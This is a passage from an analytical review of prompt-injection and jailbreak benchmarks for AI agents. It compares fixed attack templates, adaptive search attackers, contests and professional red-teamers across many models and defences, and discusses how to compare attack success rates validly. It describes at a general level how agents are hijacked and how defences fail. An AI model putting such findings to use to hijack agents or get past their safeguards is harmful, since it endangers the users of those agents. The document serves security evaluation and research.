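The researchers ran the other seven defences on AgentDojo, the benchmark for agents that use tools. The table compares AgentDojo's standard attack, a single fixed template, with a search program that had up to 800 tries per scenario. The last column shows how many ordinary tasks the agent completed.

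| Defence | Gemini 2.5 Pro, fixed template | Gemini 2.5 Pro, search | GPT-5 mini, search | Ordinary tasks, Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 75% | 74% |
| Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 47% | 75% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 21% | 95% | 69% | 73% |
| Protect AI | 15% | 90% | 81% | 39% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 49% | 39% |
| PromptGuard | 26% | 94% | 75% | 72% |
| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 56% | 59% |
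| MELON | 0% | 89% | 71% | 58% |

The fixed template never worked on GPT-5 mini, with or without a defence, so even the undefended model got a perfect score on the fixed test. But the search program succeeded against the same undefended model in three quarters of the scenarios.

The full results cover 32 combinations of model and defence, including no defence. In 12 of them, the template's success rate was 0%, while the search program's ranged from 47% to 89% and averaged 69%. In the other 20, the search program averaged 93%. The fixed test gave some indication of which combinations were harder to break, but a score of zero was almost no guide to how hard they were to break.

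Some of the differences between fixed and adaptive attacks are smaller than they seem. Nasr and colleagues write that the template's success rate was as low as 1% with the prompting defences, but that figure comes from combining Spotlighting with Meta-SecAlign, which is itself a defence. On Gemini 2.5 Pro, the template worked 28% of the time with Spotlighting and 30% without it, so even the fixed test showed that Spotlighting did little. PIGuard resisted attacks best overall, but Gemini completed only about half as many ordinary tasks with it as without it.

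### Better attacks or more tries

The search program could adapt and had hundreds of tries, both advantages over the template, and the comparison does not separate their effects. Like the template, ART's attacks are fixed, but they broke nearly every scenario in the original experiments when the evaluator made 100 tries. Giving the search program and a large fixed set the same number of tries in the same scenarios would show how much adapting adds.

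Nasr and colleagues report that the program needed a median of 73.5 tries against GPT-5 mini with Spotlighting, but they calculated this only from the scenarios it broke. The program broke 47% of the scenarios, so the median over all of them is more than 800 tries. Leaving out the unbroken scenarios is another case of survivorship bias, and it makes the defence look weaker than it was.

Results on Meta-SecAlign allow a rough comparison of contest attacks with fixed and adaptive ones. The old LLMail-Inject emails worked on it 32% of the time, far more often than AgentDojo's fixed attacks and far less often than the search program's. The scenarios and the number of tries differ, so these gaps have several causes. Still, they suggest that contest attacks are a much harder test than a standard template, and that a model's resistance to most of them is weak evidence that it would resist a determined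 attacker. The fixed tests that Nasr and colleagues criticise are mostly weaker than b³ or ART.

Against MELON on Llama 3.3 70B, the search program succeeded 76% of the time without information about how the defence worked and 95% of the time with it. This suggests that a company would gain only limited protection by keeping its defence secret.

### Hundreds of people against one program

The researchers also held an online contest with more than 500 participants, using AgentDojo scenarios, ten models and five of the defences. Participants saw the models under false names and did not know whether a defence was active. The seven highest scorers shared $14,600, with $8,000 for first place. Each challenge also had a $200 prize for the shortest successful attack, which others could take over by finding a shorter one. A successful attack scored 5,000 points minus its length in tokens, the word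 fragments that models process. The pool must therefore lean towards short attacks, as in HackAPrompt.

People and the search program attacked the same 29 combinations of scenario, model and defence. For each combination, at least one participant succeeded, while the program succeeded in 20 (69%). But the human result combines all participants' attempts. Only three people attempted all 29, and the best of them succeeded in 75%, while the other two did worse than the program. The program also ran only once on each combination. Its results vary a lot between runs, and Nasr and colleagues think that several independent runs would have done significantly better.

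In the contest, by contrast, the success rate per submission was higher with a defence than without it in 17 of 30 pairings of a model and a defence, and lower in only ten. With Spotlighting, for example, the rate for Gemini 2.5 Flash rose from 28.8% to 43.7%. MELON was the exception, with lower rates for five of six models. It is unlikely that so many defences made models easier to attack. Participants who had found a working attack had good reason to keep shortening and resubmitting it, and they may have done this more in some challenges than in others.

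A few of these rates are zero, including those for GPT-5 with and without Protect AI, even though people supposedly succeeded everywhere. A change in the scoring rule probably explains this. The contest counted an attack only if the agent also finished the user's own task, but the comparison with the program dropped that condition.

### The same Claude models under both kinds of test

Anthropic cites Nasr and colleagues in its 2026 system cards when it warns against relying on fixed benchmarks, and it reports adaptive tests alongside fixed ones. For coding and computer use, it uses Shade, an attack program from Gray Swan that improves with practice. For browsers, it uses its own test, which has used attacks by professional red-teamers since May.

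The table shows the share of attack attempts that succeeded, first without extra safeguards and then with them. The figures come from Anthropic's July 2026 Opus 5 card. All four models used extended thinking. The safeguards in the coding and computer-use tests are probes, which check what the agent reads for injected instructions. The browser test adds a classifier that blocks dangerous actions, and Anthropic calls this combination auto mode.

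| Model | Coding: 40 scenarios, 200 tries each | Computer use: 14 scenarios, 200 tries each | Browser: 129 scenarios, 10 tries each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 7.03% / 2.09% | 7.14% / 5.11% | 31.5% / 0.08% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.31% / 0.09% | 2.25% / 1.46% | 0.93% / 0% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 0.45% / 0.41% | 0.82% / 0.46% | 29.7% / 0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.56% / 0.18% | 0.54% / 0.25% | 3.70% / 0% |

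On the fixed benchmark that replaced ART, these four models have similar attack success rates within 15 tries, from 2.0% for Opus 5 to 5.9% for Sonnet 5. Opus 4.8 is almost tied with Sonnet 5. In adaptive tests without safeguards, however, tries against Opus 4.8 succeeded about 34 times as often as tries against Sonnet 5 in the browser, and 23 times as often in coding. Sonnet 5 had the best results in both of those adaptive tests, despite having the worst fixed score of the four.

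Anthropic reported the best result yet on an external prompt-injection benchmark from Gray Swan when it released Mythos 5. In the browser test, however, attackers succeeded in nearly 30% of attempts against the same model when it had no safeguards. The small gaps on the fixed benchmark did not indicate differences this large.

Differences in scenarios could explain some of this, because the fixed benchmark has its own scenarios and Anthropic ran the browser test inside its Cowork product. Testing an adaptive attacker on the fixed benchmark's scenarios would make the comparison much cleaner.

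The failure rates also depend on how many tries the attacker gets. Opus 5 failed in 13 of the 40 coding scenarios, compared with 2.0% on the fixed benchmark, but the attacker had 200 tries at each coding scenario instead of 15. Per try, Opus 5's rates are 0.56% in the coding test and 0.2% on the fixed benchmark, less than a factor of three apart. Opus 4.8's per-try rate in the coding test is 14 times its rate on the fixed benchmark, so extra tries cannot explain that gap.

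### From 31.5% to none of 129

VentureBeat, a technology news site, led its comparison of safety disclosures with the fact that attackers hijacked Opus 4.8's browser agent 31.5% of the time before safeguards. Two months later, Anthropic reported that no attack succeeded against Opus 5 in any of the 129 browser scenarios. Anyone who compares these two figures will greatly overestimate how much the model improved.

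Attackers broke none of the 129 scenarios on Opus 5 with auto mode on. Without safeguards, they broke 11 with thinking and 15 without thinking. This is still a large improvement over Opus 4.8. With thinking and no safeguards, the share of attempts that succeeded fell from 31.5% to 3.7%, and the number of broken scenarios fell from 81 to 11. With auto mode on, Opus 4.8 failed in only one scenario, so upgrading the model prevented one more failure.

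The safeguards improved separately. VentureBeat reports an attack success rate of 0.5% for Opus 4.8 with the protections in place in May, or about six successful attempts. Anthropic's July figure for the same model in auto mode is 0.08%, or one successful attempt. Developers who build a browser agent directly on Anthropic's API don't get these protections by default, according to VentureBeat, so the unprotected rate is the relevant one for them.

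Even though none of the 129 scenarios were broken, the true share that an equally capable attacker could break within ten tries might be as high as 2.3%, assuming the scenarios were a random sample of such situations. On the other hand, Anthropic points out that its attackers could optimise against the test scenarios and try repeatedly, while a real attacker usually does not know the target's exact setup and risks detection with each attempt.

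### What fixed sets do better

VentureBeat's comparison also shows why fixed sets remain useful. OpenAI reported a robustness score of 0.963 for GPT-5.5 against known attacks on connectors, which link the model to outside services. The two companies used different attacks, scenarios and units, so this score can't be compared directly with Anthropic's 31.5%, even though it looks much better. On the fixed benchmark in Anthropic's cards, where both models faced the same attacks, GPT-5.5 was nearly four times as vulnerable as Opus 4.8 within 15 tries. An adaptive test by one company could have shown buyers which model was more vulnerable only if it had included the other company's model.

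Running the same attacks on every model also makes small changes easier to detect. If an adaptive attacker breaks more scenarios on a new model than on the old one, the new model may be less secure or the attacker may have been lucky. With a fixed set, the evaluator can look up which attacks changed from failure to success, and can rerun them years later on both old and new models.

A fixed attack set is also cheaper to run. One pass through that benchmark takes 1,130 agent runs. The three adaptive tests in the table take about 12,000 tries for each model and setting, plus the expense of training the attacking program and hiring professionals. A contest is expensive too, but its organisers pay once and can reuse the attacks on every later model.

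The organisers kept attacks that had beaten the models available at the time, so a fixed set can show that a new model still has an old weakness, but it contains few attacks on new weaknesses. Developers also learn to block the old attacks. A bad score is therefore good evidence of a problem, but a good score becomes less informative as the set ages. A fixed set is probably better than adaptive attackers for a quick check before each software update, because the purpose is to catch known failures that have returned.

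### Adaptive tests have selection effects too

The result of an adaptive test depends on how strong the attacker is. In Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6, the original version of the Shade attacker broke none of the computer-use scenarios within 200 tries when the model used extended thinking. Opus 4.5 had also scored 0%, so Anthropic asked Gray Swan for a stronger version, which broke 78.6% of scenarios on Opus 4.6 without safeguards and 57.1% with them. The first test alone would have made the same model look nearly impossible to hijack.

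The techniques an attacker starts with matter as much as its persistence. Anthropic's earlier browser attacker, described at the launch of Opus 4.5, tried and combined techniques already known to be effective, so they had been selected for past success, much like the attacks in a benchmark. With 100 tries per environment, it succeeded in 8.0% of tries against Opus 4.5 without safeguards and 1.4% with improved safeguards. In February 2026, a version given ten tries in each of 389 scenarios succeeded in 0.29% of tries against Opus 4.6 with thinking and no safeguards. By May, professional red-teamers were supplying the attacks, the scenarios were different, and the rate for Opus 4.8 was 31.5%. This roughly hundredfold increase almost certainly comes mainly from the change of test, though Opus 4.8 may also be weaker than Opus 4.6 in some respects.

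Shade's coding attacker has a bias that resembles the one in contest benchmarks. Gray Swan optimises it on earlier models and then uses it against the newest ones in the same 40 scenarios. A new model may do well partly because the attacker was optimised for other models' weaknesses. This bias may be modest if attacks transfer well between models, and there is some evidence that they do. In *Climbing the Hill*, Yin, Jin and colleagues (2026) found that an attacking model trained against GPT-5.6 Terra also succeeded against six other frontier models.

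Researchers' choice of defences is also a form of selection. Nasr and colleagues left out designs in which the agent fixes its plan before reading any untrusted text, because their attack was bound to fail in most of the chosen scenarios. They argue that such designs suit only some tasks and make agents less useful. That is a fair reason to study these designs separately, but leaving them out means that the failure of all 12 tested defences does not show that every defence fails. Like the excluded designs, Cheng and Tsao's split agent relies on its design for protection, not on the model's judgement.

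When the attacker changes, results are much easier to interpret if some of the same models are tested against both the old and new versions. Anthropic did this for computer use in February, when it ran both versions of Shade on Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6. The published coding results don't include this comparison. Shade broke no coding scenarios on Opus 4.6 in February and 23 of 40 on Opus 4.8 in May. Without a score for Opus 4.6 against the May attacker, outsiders cannot tell how much of the change came from the model rather than the attacker.

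## Where the benchmarks agree and disagree

b³, ART and the Arena mostly agree on which models are hardest to attack. This is expected, because fixed attack sets allow models to be compared on the same attacks. The benchmarks' results differ on what makes a model robust, and the cause of this disagreement is hard to isolate because the three tests differ in so many ways.

| | b³ | ART | Arena |
|---|---|---|---|
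| Attempts kept | 210 of 194,331 (0.1%) | 4,700 of about 1.8 million (0.26%) | 2,679 of 271,588 (1.0%) |
| Selection rule | Highest average score over seven models | Up to five successes per model and scenario | Up to nine successes per model and scenario |
| Main source models | Not reported; three of the seven are OpenAI's | 22 models in almost equal shares | Weak models; seven of the 13 supplied 70% |
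| What is public | Test software and a weaker set of attacks | Example scenarios; the attacks stay private | Test software and 95 attacks that beat Qwen3 VL |
| What the score averages | Partial credit, over 30 snapshots with 21 attacks each and five runs per attack | Scenarios broken within 1, 10 or 100 tries | Successful attacks, with one run each |

### Claude, model size and open weights

Claude models did well on all three benchmarks. In the 2026 version of b³, Bazinska and colleagues list Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, both with reasoning, as the most secure models, followed by Haiku 4.5 without reasoning. Grok 4, which led the 2025 version, now ranks below them. In ART, o3 was the most robust model and Claude models took the next four places. Dziemian and colleagues found that the Claude family was the most robust in the Arena's benchmark runs.

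The choice of models used to collect attacks probably did not help Claude, because participants attacked Claude models in all three projects, which if anything should have made those models' scores worse. Anthropic did have other advantages, since it sponsored both contests, proposed the Arena and helped write the Arena paper, and ART's sponsors received attack data they could train on. But Claude 3.7 Sonnet did well in ART before those data existed, and b³ came from a different company. The benchmarks' agreement about Claude is therefore fairly strong evidence, although the UK AI Security Institute contributed to all three projects.

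The benchmarks also agree that larger models are not reliably safer. Bazinska and colleagues found no meaningful advantage for larger models without reasoning, and Zou and colleagues found only a limited correlation between size and robustness.

Open-weight models generally did worse than closed ones. Bazinska and colleagues caution that closed models often run behind extra safety filters, so their comparison is partly between whole systems and bare models. The filters are probably not the whole explanation, because the Arena's organisers asked vendors to switch them off and open-weight models still did worse than the Claude and GPT families.

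### Models that appear in more than one benchmark

Nine models appear in both b³ and the Arena. The table shows results for six of them on b³ with reasoning and on the Arena's benchmark.

| Model | b³ | Arena |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1st | In the most robust family |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 2nd | In the most robust family |
| Grok 4 | 0.20 | In the next group |
| GPT-5 | 0.28 | In the next group |
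| Kimi K2 Thinking | 0.34 | 30% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.36 | 45% |

The two projects used different participants, scenarios and selection rules but ranked the six models in nearly the same order, at least for models this far apart. Even if the Arena's ranking reverses both the Claude pair and the pair below it, Spearman's correlation is 0.89, and fewer than 2% of random rankings of six models would match that well.

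The benchmarks agree less closely than they appear to, because the Arena ran most models without reasoning. In one comparison with matching settings, GPT-5.1 without reasoning did worse than Kimi K2 Thinking on b³, but the GPT models did better than Kimi in the Arena.

ART's ranking of models agrees less with b³'s. Of three models that ART tested and that have b³ scores for reasoning, Claude 3.7 Sonnet is the most robust on both benchmarks. Gemini 2.5 Pro is more robust than o4-mini on b³ (0.36 against 0.40, where lower is better) but less robust in ART, where o4-mini also judged the answers.

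Gemini 2.5 Pro is the only model in all three benchmarks. It ranked eighth of 19 in ART, near the middle in b³ and among the weakest in the Arena. It was not one of the models attacked to build ART's pool, but it was for the other two benchmarks. The Arena also compared it with newer models and included computer use, where it did worst. One model is not enough to tell which of these differences mattered most.

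### Does reasoning help?

Bazinska and colleagues tested 13 models with reasoning on and with it off or set to a minimum. Reasoning made most of them clearly more secure, and only two very small models, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and GPT-5 nano, became less secure. The researchers write that this "contradicts" the ART paper's conclusions.

In the ART paper, Zou and colleagues called their evidence on reasoning inconclusive. They had only two direct comparisons. Thinking helped Claude 3.7 Sonnet slightly, while more reasoning effort made no real difference for o3-mini. The o3-mini comparison doesn't test the same thing as b³, because the model reasons at both effort levels. Their third example compared Gemini 2.5 Pro with other Gemini models, which differ in much more than reasoning.

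*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* reports transfer rates that can be used to check whether the choice of source models affects the answer. The table shows how often attacks from different sources succeeded against the two versions of Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

| Where participants found the attacks | Success without thinking | Success with thinking |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet without thinking | 42% | 23% |
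| Claude 3.7 Sonnet with thinking | 36% | 37% |
| Eight models that do not reason | 15.0% | 13.3% |
| o1, o3 and o3-mini (at two settings) | 18.0% | 17.8% |

A benchmark built only from attacks on the version without thinking would suggest that thinking cuts the success rate almost by half. If the attacks all came from the version with thinking, thinking would seem to make no difference. The results in the last two rows differ in the same direction, but differences that small could be chance.

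Four of b³'s seven collection models (Mistral Large, GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Haiku) do not reason before they answer, so an attack could get a high average without working well on a reasoning model. That would make reasoning look more protective than it is. ART gave at least five of its 22 quotas to reasoning models. The selection rule could explain part of the disagreement, but probably not all of it, because even in ART the first two rows average 39% without thinking and 30% with it.

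The scenarios may contribute too. In a third of the b³ snapshots, the model under attack also judges its own output, so reasoning could help both when the model writes the output and when it judges that output. Comparing the benefit of reasoning at each defence level would show how much this matters.

Other evidence is mixed. In the Arena, Kimi K2 did better with thinking (30%) than without (35%), but b³ lists the two as separate models, so they may differ in other ways. In Anthropic's later ART results, thinking helped two Claude models and hurt two, but no difference was much larger than one scenario out of 19. Reasoning probably helps many models somewhat, and b³ is the best evidence because it has by far the most direct comparisons. Dziemian and colleagues plan to test models with and without thinking in their next contest.

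### Does capability help?

Bazinska and colleagues report a clear correlation between capability and security, with exceptions. GPT-5.1 and Kimi K2 Thinking, the two most capable models they tested, ranked only 8th and 14th in security. In both contests, the correlation between capability and attack success was −0.31, which the organisers describe as limited or weak.

All three correlations have the same sign, and chance could account for much of the difference in strength. With the Arena's 13 models, the 95% interval around −0.31 runs from about −0.74 to 0.29, and the reported p-value is 0.3. Pooling the contests and treating all their models as independent narrows the interval to about −0.61 to 0.06. If the true correlation were −0.5, a study of the Arena's size would find no significant result about 60% of the time, and one of ART's size about 40% of the time.

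The number of tries cannot explain the disagreement. ART's most quoted figures are for up to 100 tries, but Zou and colleagues calculated the correlation from the average success of single attacks. The b³ score also averages over runs instead of taking the best one, and the Arena's figure is the success rate per attempt.

A weak correlation can also occur without selection. ART's −0.31 comes from selected attacks, but Dziemian and colleagues calculated theirs from the contest's success rates, which include all the failed attacks. The b³ selection rule may still have strengthened the correlation in b³. Bazinska and colleagues could check by recalculating it on a random sample of their attack pool.

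The benchmarks also measured capability differently. Both contests used GPQA, a science test, while b³ used an index of agentic tasks such as working in a command line and handling customer service. A model that keeps track of its instructions through a long task may also be better at ignoring an attacker's instructions, and science questions test that ability much less. Comparing the b³ scores with GPQA results would show how much the choice of measure matters and wouldn't require any new attacks.

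Each benchmark used its own scenarios and mostly its own models, so the published data cannot separate the effects of the two. Running the same dozen models on all three benchmarks would remove the difference in models.

Capability is a poor guide to how secure an individual model is, whatever the true correlation. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 both score about 85% on GPQA, but attack attempts in the Arena succeeded 8.5% of the time on Gemini and 4.8% on Kimi. Within the Claude family, attack success rates in the Arena fell as capability rose, from 1.3% for Haiku 4.5 to 0.5% for Opus 4.5, but on b³ Haiku 4.5 scored better than the more capable Sonnet 4.5. Dziemian and colleagues think the model family and its training matter more than capability, and the results for Claude on all three benchmarks support this view.

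### When are two success rates comparable?

Chouldechova and colleagues set out two conditions that together justify comparing attack success rates (ASRs). They treat each ASR as an estimate, so comparing two ASRs means comparing the quantities they estimate. The first condition, conceptual coherence, is that comparing those quantities makes sense. A medical trial that compared two-year survival on a new drug with three-year survival on the old one would fail this condition, however many patients took part. The second condition, measurement validity, is that each ASR accurately measures its intended quantity.

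They want evaluators to write down a threat model that defines that quantity. It has to cover the attacker's goals, resources and information, as well as what counts as success. The evaluator must also say how to combine repeated tries, because the average success rate with one try isn't enough to predict the result over many. Suppose 20 of 100 harmful requests always succeed and the rest never do. The success rate is 20% with either one try or 49. If instead every request has a 20% chance of succeeding on each try, the rate is 20% with one try but almost 100% with 49.

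Chouldechova and colleagues repeated an experiment on Llama 2 13B Chat, an older open-weight model, sampling 49 responses to each of 100 harmful requests under each of 49 settings. With one try, about 20% of requests succeeded under most settings. When one success in 49 tries was enough, the rate rose steeply as the settings made the model's word choice more random. With more randomness, many requests that had almost never worked succeeded occasionally, while others succeeded less often. The original study concluded that some settings make models more vulnerable, but much of the effect came from counting the best of many tries. The smaller 7B model did become more vulnerable per try as randomness increased, which partly supports the original claim.

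Repetition is also a strong attack by itself. Chu and colleagues compared 17 jailbreaking methods, each given about 50 tries, against a baseline of asking plainly once. On Llama 2 7B Chat, the baseline succeeded 31% of the time and the best method 88%, while most of the sophisticated methods scored below 60%. Chouldechova and colleagues asked the plain question 50 times, with the randomness turned up, and succeeded on 83% of the requests. The two studies used different judges, so the 83% and 88% aren't strictly comparable, but a new method should still have to beat simple repetition.

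### Harmless requests and uneven judges

An ASR can also be invalid because the "harmful" requests are harmless. One of Chu and colleagues' requests asked about the subscription model of adult websites. Chouldechova and colleagues checked the ten requests on political activities against OpenAI's usage policy and found that answering one would clearly break the policy, answering two clearly would not, and the other seven were borderline. Chu and colleagues had reported success rates above 80% in this category for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, but those rates are weak evidence of how safe either model is.

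The contests are less exposed to this problem because most of their scenarios specify a concrete action, such as deleting a calendar or leaking a file. But their judges also make different errors on different models. In one published result that Chouldechova and colleagues cite, a rule-based judge gave success rates of 24% for Claude Haiku and 40% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while an LLM judge reversed the order, with 64% and 36%.

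Their theoretical result explains how this happens. As before, let t be the share of real successes that the judge correctly counts as successes, and f the share of failures that it wrongly counts as successes. If t and f are the same for two models, the reported gap between their success rates is (t − f) times the true gap. An imperfect judge that is better than chance therefore shrinks the gap but keeps the models in the same order. If f differs between the models, their order may change, especially when real successes are rare.

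Suppose attacks actually succeed 0.5% of the time on model A and 1% on model B, and the judge correctly identifies 90% of the successes on both. If it wrongly counts 0.7% of failed attacks on A as successes, but only 0.1% of those on B, the reported success rates are about 1.15% for A and 1.0% for B. A difference of 0.6 percentage points in the judge's false positive rate is enough to make the safer model look worse. Chouldechova and colleagues therefore recommend that evaluators report the judge's errors separately for each model.

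Their conditions are demanding, and a comparison that does not meet them may still reach the right conclusion. They also limit their argument to red teaming that aims to measure something. A single working attack proves that a weakness exists, whatever the success rate.

### Applying the conditions to Gemini 2.5 Pro

Gemini 2.5 Pro has a vulnerability score of 0.36 on b³, and 45% of the Arena's selected attacks succeeded against it. The b³ score gives partial credit, while most Arena scenarios require a completed action that the agent also hides from the user. The goals and selection rules differ too. The comparison therefore fails the first condition and doesn't show that the Arena's attacks are stronger. Better judges or more runs would not fix this. The same model's results of 8.5% in the Arena contest and nearly 100% in ART after 100 tries are also different quantities.

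A comparison within the Arena works better. The Arena's attacks succeeded 45% of the time on Gemini 2.5 Pro and 30% of the time on Kimi K2 Thinking. These figures aren't quite comparable, because Kimi cannot read images and faced only 2,449 of the 2,679 attacks. But Gemini is more vulnerable even on the attacks that both models faced. Their success rate against Gemini would be about 39% if all of the other 230 attacks succeeded against it, and about 50% if none did.

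The second condition is harder to check because Dziemian and colleagues do not report the LLM judge's errors for each model. They chose the judge's pass mark from experience with earlier contests and did not tune it on these data. The judge's errors would have to favour Kimi by at least nine percentage points to erase the difference between Gemini and Kimi. That would take a large bias, since a program also checks the agent's actions in most scenarios. A much smaller bias would erase the difference between two robust models with contest rates of 0.5% and 1.0%.

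The contest rates of GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 are not directly comparable, even though they come from the same contest, because the GPT-5.1 rate covers only the last round, when participants had already had time to practise. The benchmark gives a fairer comparison because both models faced the same attacks.
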